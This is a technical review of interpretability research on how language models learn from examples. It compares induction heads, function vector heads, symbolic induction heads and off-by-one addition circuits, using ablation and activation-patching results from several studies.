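Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared heads using their weights alone. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$ are the angles between the best-aligned directions of two 64-dimensional subspaces, their measure of overlap is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i .$$

This measure is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random subspaces in GPT-2, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. It gives every direction equal weight, so it can detect a channel spread across many directions, whereas Merullo and colleagues searched for one dominant component.

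In GPT-2, some of the largest overlaps were between what previous-token heads write and what induction heads read. The previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 stood out, and these are also the first two on Song and colleagues' list. Head 4.11 overlapped strongly with many later heads, which supports the idea that many heads read what one head writes.

Heads with the same role also tended to overlap, but with many exceptions. Averaged over the roles and the kinds of weights compared, a pair of heads with the same role overlapped more than another pair about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a two-layer model without feedforward networks, the top two previous-token heads both overlapped strongly with the top induction head but not with the second-ranked induction head, so they wrote to a shared channel that only the first of these induction heads read from.

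Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found less sharing between the subspaces that attention heads write to. They studied a 67-million-parameter language model in which all but one of the heads in one layer attend to the previous token to some extent. The subspaces these heads write to overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly more.

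Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. It also doesn't test the bridge hypothesis directly, because they didn't select heads that feed induction heads. Even the strongest previous-token head in the layer gave the previous token only about 60 per cent of its attention. A small shared subspace could be hard to detect among everything else that such heads write. Still, the result suggests that attending to the previous token is not enough to make heads write to the same subspace.

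Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, started from GPT-2's activations instead of its heads. They divided the residual stream into perpendicular subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, without specifying which information to look for. They then used activation patching on one subspace at a time to see where known circuits keep particular information. On a scale from 0 (effects spread evenly over the subspaces) to 1 (effects concentrated in a single subspace), their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.21 for a random division.

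This supports the view that a model keeps a piece of information, such as the previous token's identity, in a particular subspace, but it doesn't establish that heads in different layers use the same one. As a next step, Huang and Hahn suggest tracing which heads read from and write to each subspace.

### How could a shared subspace arise?

Song and colleagues don't explain where the bridge subspace comes from, and theories of simpler models explain it only partly. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, only four subspaces of the residual stream are active, and one of them holds what the first head wrote. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, each head's output matrices rotate what the head writes into a separate subspace, and a later head can select the subspace it needs. Both analyses use one head per layer, so they don't show what happens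 when several heads in a layer could pass on the same information.

One plausible cause of sharing is that later heads adopt the subspace used by the first connection to form. Once an induction head reads from some subspace, a second previous-token head can reduce the model's error by writing there, whereas writing where no head reads would not help at first. Likewise, a second induction head would at first reduce the error only by reading where a previous-token head already writes. Researchers could test this in the Pythia models, which have many public training checkpoints, by checking whether heads that form later align with a subspace already in use.

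## Are induction heads or function vector heads responsible for learning from examples?

An induction head copies a token from earlier in the prompt, so it can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" on its own, because "Cairo" doesn't appear there. Function vector heads could help with such prompts because their output encodes the task that the examples show, and later layers can then apply it to the last item. If learning from examples depends mostly on these heads, induction heads explain less of in-context learning than Song and colleagues suggest.

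### How researchers find function vectors

Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, discovered function vectors at about the same time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the Todd group's method, which scores one head at a time. For the task of giving antonyms, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts, each with ten pairs of antonyms and a new word at the end. Record the head's output at the last position and average it over the prompts. Call the average $\bar a$.
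2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might be followed by "small" and "big" by "cold". The examples no longer show the task, and the model gives the right answer less often.
3. Run the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ again, but replace the head's output with $\bar a$. The head's score is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ \text{output} = \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

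The new word differs from prompt to prompt, so the average can contain only what the prompts have in common, not the answer for any particular word. The prompts share a format as well as a task.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these average outputs over the top-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt summed over the top 2 per cent of heads and added the result to the residual stream a third of the way through the network. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling.

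The score tests whether a single head is sufficient, so it can miss the early steps of a chain. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a head is unnecessary.

Function vectors can also depend on composition. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests Gemma 2-2B on sequences in which the last item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the model got 1 per cent of the ABA prompts right, and adding a function vector raised this to 86 per cent. When the researchers also disabled nine later heads that retrieve the answer, accuracy fell to 13 per cent. The vector therefore worked mainly through later attention heads. This is a case of attention layers composing, but it does not necessarily involve the token matching of an induction circuit.

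### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. They ranked every head by its induction score and by its function vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both measures, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

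But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A long list of induction heads therefore probably includes some function vector heads, and removing all the heads on the list doesn't show which kind mattered.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations in two ways. In both, they used 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt, and replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of heads with averages. In the first version, they ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Ablating induction heads harmed performance more than ablating random heads, and ablating function vector heads harmed it more still.

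The second version left the top 2 per cent of function vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did much more. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind had a similar effect.

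This is good evidence that large models can do these tasks without most of their dedicated induction heads. However, the comparison favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt select them for their effect on few-shot answers (answers to prompts with a few examples), but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. They use different tasks for scoring and testing, so the result isn't circular. But they also exclude the top function vector heads from the induction list, which removes the heads most likely to matter for few-shot tasks. If some of those heads find the task by matching similar items in the prompt, excluding them attributes that matching to the function vector mechanism.

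The induction score may also be too narrow. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head, which copies whole words or phrases by meaning instead of copying single tokens. These concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating words. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A score based on random tokens mainly finds token-level heads, so Yin and Steinhardt may have left many concept-level heads active.

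Function vector heads aren't all alike either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the labels in the examples and finds that some of them work against the correct answer.

### Do induction heads turn into function vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined the seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000, though these timings are approximate because there were only eight checkpoints. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, so function vector heads can't explain the early gains.

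Many of the heads that ended training with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier, and these fell as the function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, and they offer two conjectures to explain this.

The first explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The simpler induction mechanism would help the model learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the one-way change from induction heads to function vector heads, but it doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

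The second explanation is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention has to serve several purposes, even though they still do induction. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance a lot. If the combination were what made function vector heads important, those with low induction scores should matter less.

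Bau Lab has since tested part of the first conjecture by discouraging induction during training. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text, but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. For example, if "Harry Potter" had already appeared, the model got no training signal for predicting "Potter" after a later "Harry". This excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens from the training signal. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in a normally trained model.

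Despite this, the model learned from examples about as well as the normal one. On 34 tasks such as naming capitals, it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the normal model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the test item, it did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered for these tasks. (Both averages are low, partly because the models could hardly do some of the tasks, such as translation.)

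Function vector heads can therefore form without a sudden rise of strong induction heads. A weaker form of the first conjecture could still be true, in which function vector heads develop from heads that match, whether or not those heads also copy. The training didn't eliminate matching. Some heads still attended to the token that followed an earlier match, although six of the ten that did this most strongly made that token less likely.

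### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are essential for learning from examples. Like Yin and Steinhardt, they measured few-shot accuracy and replaced head outputs with averages, so neither choice can explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. But Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads. Their results agree with the first version of Yin and Steinhardt's experiment, in which induction heads also mattered more than random ones.

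One of their results is hard to attribute to function vector heads. They took standard tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and replaced the usual labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Removing the 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads that ranked highest for induction, about ten heads, reduced performance by around 20 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it much less. Removing the top 3 per cent had no further effect, so the heads responsible must be near the top of the induction ranking. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, few of those ten would be among its top function vector heads.

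The experiment that blocked only the induction pattern is less decisive than it seems. In a prompt of the form "grape shark: Foo", every label follows a colon, so the block stops the final colon from attending to any earlier label. If a blocked head also carried a function vector and attended to the labels from the final colon, it would lose that input too.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides evidence from training. The samples that contributed most to induction heads included a lot of repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML. Duplicating these samples made induction heads form faster, and removing the samples made them form more slowly. The models' use of context improved or worsened along with the heads. However, the models had only 14 to 160 million parameters, and the researchers measured use of context by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text, not by few-shot accuracy.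 Repetitive text might also teach a model to use context without induction heads, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses a task very close to induction. The model sees lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and has to copy a new list. The intact, instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B followed a letter with the right next one 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 28 per cent when the researchers disabled 50 induction heads, and to 90 per cent when they disabled 50 random heads. With 100 heads disabled, the figures were 12 and 21 per cent, so removing almost any 100 heads ruins performance. The result at 50 heads shows that induction heads matter for copying in order, but it is little evidence about tasks like naming capitals, and the researchers didn't exclude function vector heads.

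### How much depends on the choice of method?

The studies differ in three main ways:

| Study | What it measured | How it weakened induction heads | Were top function vector heads spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Few-shot accuracy and late-context loss | Average outputs, also checked with zeros | Yes, in the second version |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Few-shot accuracy | Average outputs | No |
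| *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* | Copying lists in order | Zero attention | No |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Late-context loss | Changes to the training data | No |
| Song and colleagues | Accuracy on normal and symbolised prompts | Zero attention | No |

Which type of head matters more can depend on how learning from examples is measured. Olsson and colleagues based their original proposal about induction heads on late-context loss, which compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened late-context loss more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Removing function vector heads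 reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

Ordinary text repeats itself, so a name in the first paragraph will often return later, and an induction head can complete it. When Bau Lab computed the late-context measure only on tokens that copying can't predict, the normal model no longer showed a sudden improvement early in training. Few-shot scores and the late-context measure can even move in opposite directions. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the scores rose during training while the measure fell, because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones.

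The method of ablation matters less. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their experiment, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros and with the outputs of randomly chosen other heads, and their findings held. In a test where a model sees 500 random words and then one of them again, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* finds that zeroing a head's attention has a stronger effect than making the head attend equally to everything, though both effects are in the same direction. Song and colleagues zeroed attention, so their accuracy losses may be larger than a milder method would have produced.

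The disagreement about few-shot accuracy therefore comes mainly from exclusion. The tasks also differ. Crosbie and Shutova's arbitrary labels have to come from the prompt, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating from English to German, need an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. We expect copying to matter more when the prompt contains the answer.

### Do the results hold for other ways of training?

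*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) repeats the exclusion experiment on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second starts with four layers and grows to 36 by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third is a looped model, which applies one block of eight layers twice.

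In all three models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot scores more, and removing induction heads reduced the late-context measure more. This supports Yin and Steinhardt on both points. But removing many induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, even on few-shot tasks. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how a model gets its depth.

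A possible reason comes from the grown model, where ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network. Growth copied these early heads into later layers, so the finished model had strong induction heads throughout its depth.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by changing the training data. They mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into ordinary text, and compared the resulting models with ones trained on ordinary text alone, using the same amount of computation. At 130 and 500 million parameters, the models trained with the added sequences showed induction activity in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. At a billion parameters, training on ordinary text alone produced more induction activity.

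The extra activity didn't help the models learn from examples. Few-shot scores on standard benchmarks were nearly the same with and without the copied sequences. On simple tasks such as capitalising words, the best billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text.

Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. Accuracy on the simple tasks fell by 19.5 per cent in the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, and by 14.5 per cent in the one trained with copied sequences. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent respectively. They suggest that the copied sequences created redundant induction heads, so the model depended less on any single one. A high induction score therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on a head. They don't report excluding function vector heads from the removal, so part of the drop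 may come from losing those.

### Do function vectors survive a change of format?

If function vectors represent a rule abstractly, the vector for "antonym" should be much the same however the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, and three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

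Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple choice. But when the researchers copied activations from prompts in one format into prompts in another, the method still identified the same function vector heads. So these heads work across formats, but their output depends strongly on the format.

Function vectors can change a model's output. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations, and the last word was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words such as "doux", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

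Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They found a largely separate set, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In the same test, concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points. But their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors from a matching format, and they had very little effect on prompts without examples.

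In this study, a format is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it differs from the format in which the vector is applied, regardless of whether it was rare in training. Even so, the results make function vectors a poor candidate for a format-independent representation of hidden rules. They seem to encode something closer to "answer with an English antonym" than to the antonym relation itself.

### What does this mean for symbolised prompts?

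Song and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores without checking whether any were function vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, this removes every head above about the 95th percentile. The top function vector heads tend to rank just below that percentile, so some probably rank above it. Part of the damage on symbolised prompts could therefore come from losing function vector heads.

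There are two reasons to doubt that this explains all of it. First, Yin and Steinhardt found very low function vector scores in Llama 2, and Llama2-7B is one of the models Song and colleagues tested. Second, function vectors seem poorly suited to supplying arbitrary labels. If the symbols change from prompt to prompt, with plants labelled `!%` in one and `&*` in another, averaging over prompts removes the link between plants and any particular symbol. The resulting vector could still cause later layers to output a category label, but another mechanism would have to find the right one. An induction head could do this by matching lettuce with celery.

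A function vector computed from a single prompt might retain the link. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) sums the outputs of function vector heads on one prompt and adds the result to prompts without examples. Researchers could use this method with symbols that change between prompts to check whether the vector transfers the particular symbols or only the general task.

A direct test would repeat the symbolised-prompt experiment twice, first removing induction heads but keeping the top function vector heads, then removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads. If the first ablation still hurt performance on symbolised prompts much more than removing random heads from the same layers, the conclusion of Song and colleagues would be much stronger. If it did no more harm than random removal, their result would mostly reflect function vector heads. Both ablations might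 also do serious damage, which would suggest that one kind of head identifies the task and the other finds the symbol.

None of the studies above ran this test on symbolised prompts. The closest is the experiment with ABA and ABB sequences, which also disabled symbolic induction heads. These heads work with positions in a pattern instead of particular tokens. With the function vector added, disabling them lowered accuracy on ABA from 86 to 65 per cent but left ABB at 89 per cent. So a function vector can sometimes fully replace what these heads contribute, but the experiment didn't test ordinary induction heads or arbitrary labels for familiar categories.

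## How do language models infer rules about roles and operations rather than words?

In the earlier experiments, the hidden rule was mostly about particular tokens, such as which symbol stands for plants. A rule can also be about a token's position in a pattern, or an operation to apply to a number. The prompt may then contain no earlier copy of the current token, or no copy of the answer, so literal induction fails. Models can still follow such rules, and researchers have traced how they do it in two cases.

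### Patterns over random tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B prompts made of random tokens, in which every line follows the pattern ABA or every line follows ABB. Here is an ABA prompt:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is `ks` because the third item in each line repeats the first. If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be `ixe`. The model was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two items in the last line.

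An ordinary induction head can't find this answer. The last token, `^`, has occurred five times before, followed by `ilege`, `iac`, `yi`, `ptest` and `ixe`. The answer, `ks`, isn't among these because it comes after a line break. Matching a longer context doesn't help either, since `ixe` is new.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last item of each complete line. At the second `iac`, they attend to the first `iac` because the tokens match. They then write where the match was (the first item) and not which token it was. This is the abstract variable A. In an ABB line, the match would be with the second item, which gives B.
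2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, act at the final `^`. They attend to the last item of each complete line and copy the variable from there. The final position now holds the prediction that the next item is an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the final `^`. They attend to the item in the current line that matches A, which is `ks`, and copy that token to the output.

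We can write an idealised version of this with the matrices used for the copying circuit. Suppose that earlier layers have marked each item with its place in the line, adding $p_1$ to the first item and $p_2$ to the second. A symbol abstraction head at the second `iac` writes $W_{OV}^{(1)} p_1$. A symbolic induction head moves this to the final position, where it becomes $v = W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} p_1$. The retrieval head's scores for `ks` and `ixe` then include, respectively,

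$$v^\top W_{QK}^{(3)}\, p_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^\top W_{QK}^{(3)}\, p_2 .$$

If the matrices produce higher scores for matching vectors, the first score is higher and the head attends to `ks`. Neither term contains a token embedding, so the same weights work for any tokens.

The attention patterns largely fit this account. They were also more focused in the second line than in the first, which suggests that the symbol abstraction heads themselves benefit from an earlier example.

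### Separating the role from the token

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues had to distinguish those that carry a role from those that carry a token. They did this with activation patching, using prompts that change one and keep the other. To test for roles, they rewrote the prompt as ABB while keeping the answer `ks`:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

They then copied a head's activation from this prompt into the ABA one. If the head carries the answer token, nothing should change, because the answer is `ks` in both prompts. If it carries the role, the model should move towards `ixe`, because the copied activation encodes that the second item repeats.

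To test for tokens, they kept the ABA rule and swapped only the two items in the last line, which changes the answer to `ixe`. The predictions are now reversed:

| Activation copied from | Expected answer if it carries the role | Expected answer if it carries the token |
|---|---|---|
| ABB prompt whose answer is `ks` | `ixe` | `ks` |
| ABA prompt whose answer is `ixe` | `ks` | `ixe` |

They measured the effect in logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. If $\ell$ is a logit before patching and $\ell^*$ the same logit after it, the effect is

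$$s = \left[\ell^*(\text{ixe}) - \ell^*(\text{ks})\right] - \left[\ell(\text{ixe}) - \ell(\text{ks})\right].$$

The role test had an effect at the last item of each complete line in early layers, and at the final `^` in intermediate layers. The token test had an effect at the final `^` in later layers. The three stages predict these positions and this order. Single heads have small effects. The strongest symbol abstraction heads shift the logit difference between the two tokens by about half a logit, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.6, so the computation must be spread over several heads.

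Yang and colleagues then removed heads of each type, starting with those with the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone. The same-layer comparison addresses the concern that damage to a few important layers explains the result, but it is a weak test because it removes the heads that matter least for this task.

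### Are these induction heads or function vector heads?

In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues reported that symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.13 with ordinary induction scores and at 0.82 with function vector scores. The later version, which uses more prompts, gives 0.11 and 0.86. They conclude that symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads and essentially the same as function vector heads. Feucht and colleagues also describe symbolic induction heads as function vector heads that perform induction over abstract variables.

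The two scores correlate highly partly because they are computed in similar ways. Both measure the effect of replacing a head's output at the final position, and both use ABA and ABB prompts. The ordinary induction score instead measures attention. Computing the function vector scores on an unrelated task, such as antonyms, would be more informative.

Still, the result complicates the comparison between induction heads and function vector heads, because some function vector heads may perform a kind of induction. Yang and colleagues also computed function vector scores at the last item of each complete line instead of at the end of the prompt. These scores correlated with symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but hardly at all with symbolic induction scores (0.06). This suggests that a function vector begins as information about individual examples, which later heads gather at the end of the prompt.

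Symbolic induction heads predict the next role from earlier lines, but mainly by lining up positions rather than matching the previous item's role. Matching roles would be the direct analogue of ordinary induction, in which a head matches the previous token. A simpler strategy is to attend to the same place in earlier lines. ABA and ABB prompts can't distinguish the two strategies, so Yang and colleagues added the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The heads' queries and keys (the two sides of the attention score) fitted an item's place in the line (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) better than the previous role (0.33 and 0.29).

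### How abstract are the variables?

If A were a perfectly abstract variable, the heads would write the same vector for it whether the repeated token was `iac` or `ptest`. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing head outputs across 40 sets of tokens and measuring how well the similarities between outputs fitted two predictions, one based only on roles and the other only on tokens.

| Type of head | Correlation with the role prediction | Correlation with the token prediction |
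|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two types mainly represent roles, but their outputs were more alike when the tokens were the same, so the variables retain some information about token identity. The first version of the paper concludes that the model probably implements "an approximate version of these computations".

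Part of the heads' output could still encode a purely abstract variable. Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs on one set of tokens, and it was over 98 per cent accurate on a completely different set. So the outputs contain the rule in a form that carries over to new tokens. This result doesn't show that the retrieval heads use only that part of the output. Patching that part alone would test this more directly.

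Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads.

They also report the same three stages in analogies between strings of letters and between words. In one word analogy, the prompt gives "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", and the model has to complete "energetic :" with "idle". Because "idle" isn't in the prompt, the last stage can't retrieve it from there. For word analogies, the heads' scores correlated weakly or negatively with their scores on other relations and tasks. These tasks therefore seem more likely to share a similar order of processing than a single circuit.

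*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* finds that the ABA and ABB circuit works before a model has seen enough examples to be accurate. As the number of examples rises from one to ten, individual heads contribute up to eight times as much. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on single-example prompts from 17 to 88 per cent. The examples therefore seem to strengthen the input to an existing circuit. If so, the model is selecting between patterns it has already learned and applying them to new tokens, which is a narrower ability than inferring a kind of rule it was never trained on.

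### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a rule that combines familiar operations in an unusual way. Every answer is one too high:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

The model should answer 7. Ye and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. In this test, the right answer never matched the answer to an earlier example, so the models couldn't succeed by copying an earlier answer.

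Ye and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit in Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers of 16 heads. They worked backwards from the output, one connection at a time, replacing activations with those from a version of the prompt that had ordinary answers. If a replacement moved the prediction from 7 towards 6, that connection helped to add the one.

They propose the following account:

1. Earlier layers do ordinary addition. After "1+1=", the model is ready to predict 2.
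2. The next token is 3. Eight previous-token heads, in layers 29 to 38, attend from the 3 back to the equals sign, which brings the expected and actual answers together at one position.
3. Six function induction heads, in layers 25 to 39, attend from the last equals sign to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, and write "+1" at the final position.
4. Four consolidation heads, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and the start-of-text token, and adjust the prediction.

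An ordinary induction head in effect infers a constant function, "output B", from one earlier case, whereas the heads here infer $f(x) = x + 1$ and apply it to a new $x$.

The timing supports the idea that addition comes first. When Ye and colleagues converted the vectors in intermediate layers directly into predictions, those for ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to diverge clearly only after layer 25. However, the function induction head in layer 25 doesn't fit, because it comes before all eight previous-token heads on the list and so must get its information in some other way.

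The account also doesn't explain how an expected 2 and an actual 3 become "+1". If the model represented numbers as points on a line, subtracting one from the other would be enough. But language models often represent numbers with sines and cosines, as Ye and colleagues point out. A number $x$ might appear as

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right)$$

for some period $T$. Adding 1 then means rotating this point by a fixed angle, and the difference between the old and new points depends on $x$. No single vector could be added to every number to increase it by one. Feedforward layers may do some of this work, because patching them also had large effects at certain positions, but Ye and colleagues studied only the attention heads in detail.

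### What happens without the six heads?

With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B got 86 per cent of off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced on the ordinary prompt. Accuracy fell to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs with zeros or averages had the same result, but replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

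The model went back to correct arithmetic, which general damage can't explain. The six heads must therefore contribute the unusual part of the task while other components do the addition. Disabling the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

The evidence that the circuit is sufficient is weaker. Ye and colleagues measured how far the model preferred the ordinary answer to the off-by-one answer, in logits. The full model scored 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the proposed circuit active, the score on off-by-one prompts was 0.56. By their measure, the circuit recovers

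$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

of the model's behaviour. But 0.56 is still positive, so on average the circuit alone slightly prefers the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89 per cent, which corresponds to a score of about −0.3, so the preference then goes the right way.

### Each head writes part of "+1"

Ye and colleagues also examined what each function induction head contributes. They took one head's output during off-by-one addition and added it at the final equals sign of a prompt such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model would normally answer 3. For every input $x$ from 0 to 9, they recorded how the logit of each digit changed. They tested the original six heads and three weaker ones.

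| Head (layer.number) | Main effect for input $x$ |
|---|---|
| 39.7 | Raises $x + 1$ |
| 32.1 | Raises digits greater than $x$ |
| 24.9 | Lowers $x$ |
| 28.6 | Lowers $x - 1$ |

None of these effects alone produces the whole function. Favouring all digits greater than $x$, for instance, doesn't distinguish "+1" from "+2". But when Ye and colleagues added the outputs of all nine heads, the sum favoured $x + 1$.

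The contributions also change with the rule. When the answers were off by −2, −1 or 2, the effect of head 39.7 changed to match. Head 25.13 specialised in shifts of two, but it also helped with shifts of one by lowering $x$. Heads 32.1 and 24.9 lowered $x$ whatever the shift. So the model seems to build each shift from parts, some of which it uses for every shift.

Together, the consolidation heads raise the score of $x$ and lower that of $x + 1$, which counteracts the function induction heads. Ye and colleagues suggest that the consolidation heads balance the two possible answers, but say that their exact role remains unclear.

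### Do the same heads help with other tasks?

The six heads also matter for tasks that don't involve sums. One uses multiple-choice questions in which every answer moves one letter along, so that B becomes C. Another is a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. Disabling the six heads lowered accuracy to 12 per cent on the shifted questions and 36 per cent on the cipher. Also disabling the three weaker heads lowered both to about zero. Since the six heads were identified in an experiment on digits, these results are good evidence that they handle shifts more generally.

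Base-8 addition shows the limits of this. It uses only the digits 0 to 7, so it carries at 8 instead of 10. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples and then one of three kinds of sum, with 100 prompts for each kind:

| Sum | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Prompts in which the model changed the correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93 (no change needed) |
| 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |
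| 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |

For the kinds of sum in this table, the rule is to add 2 to the ordinary answer if the final digits add up to at least 8. The model can infer "add 2" elsewhere, but here it rarely added 2 when needed and occasionally changed an answer that was already right. Without the six heads, it gave the ordinary answer in all 300 cases, so the heads cause both its correct and its incorrect changes. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may not be able to infer both the condition and the shift. Overall accuracy on base-8 addition would hide this, because many sums have the same answer in base 8 and base 10.

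Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. In Llama-2, the heads' combined output was closer to "+2", and the model solved only 6 per cent of single-digit problems. Its function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, whereas the function vector heads that Todd's group listed are all before layer 20.

This seems to conflict with the finding that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads largely coincide, but which heads count as function vector heads probably depends on the task. Yang and colleagues computed function vector scores on the ABA and ABB task itself, while Ye and colleagues used an existing list of heads based on other tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads belong to the same broad family, but act in late layers because they carry out the last step of a multi-step task.

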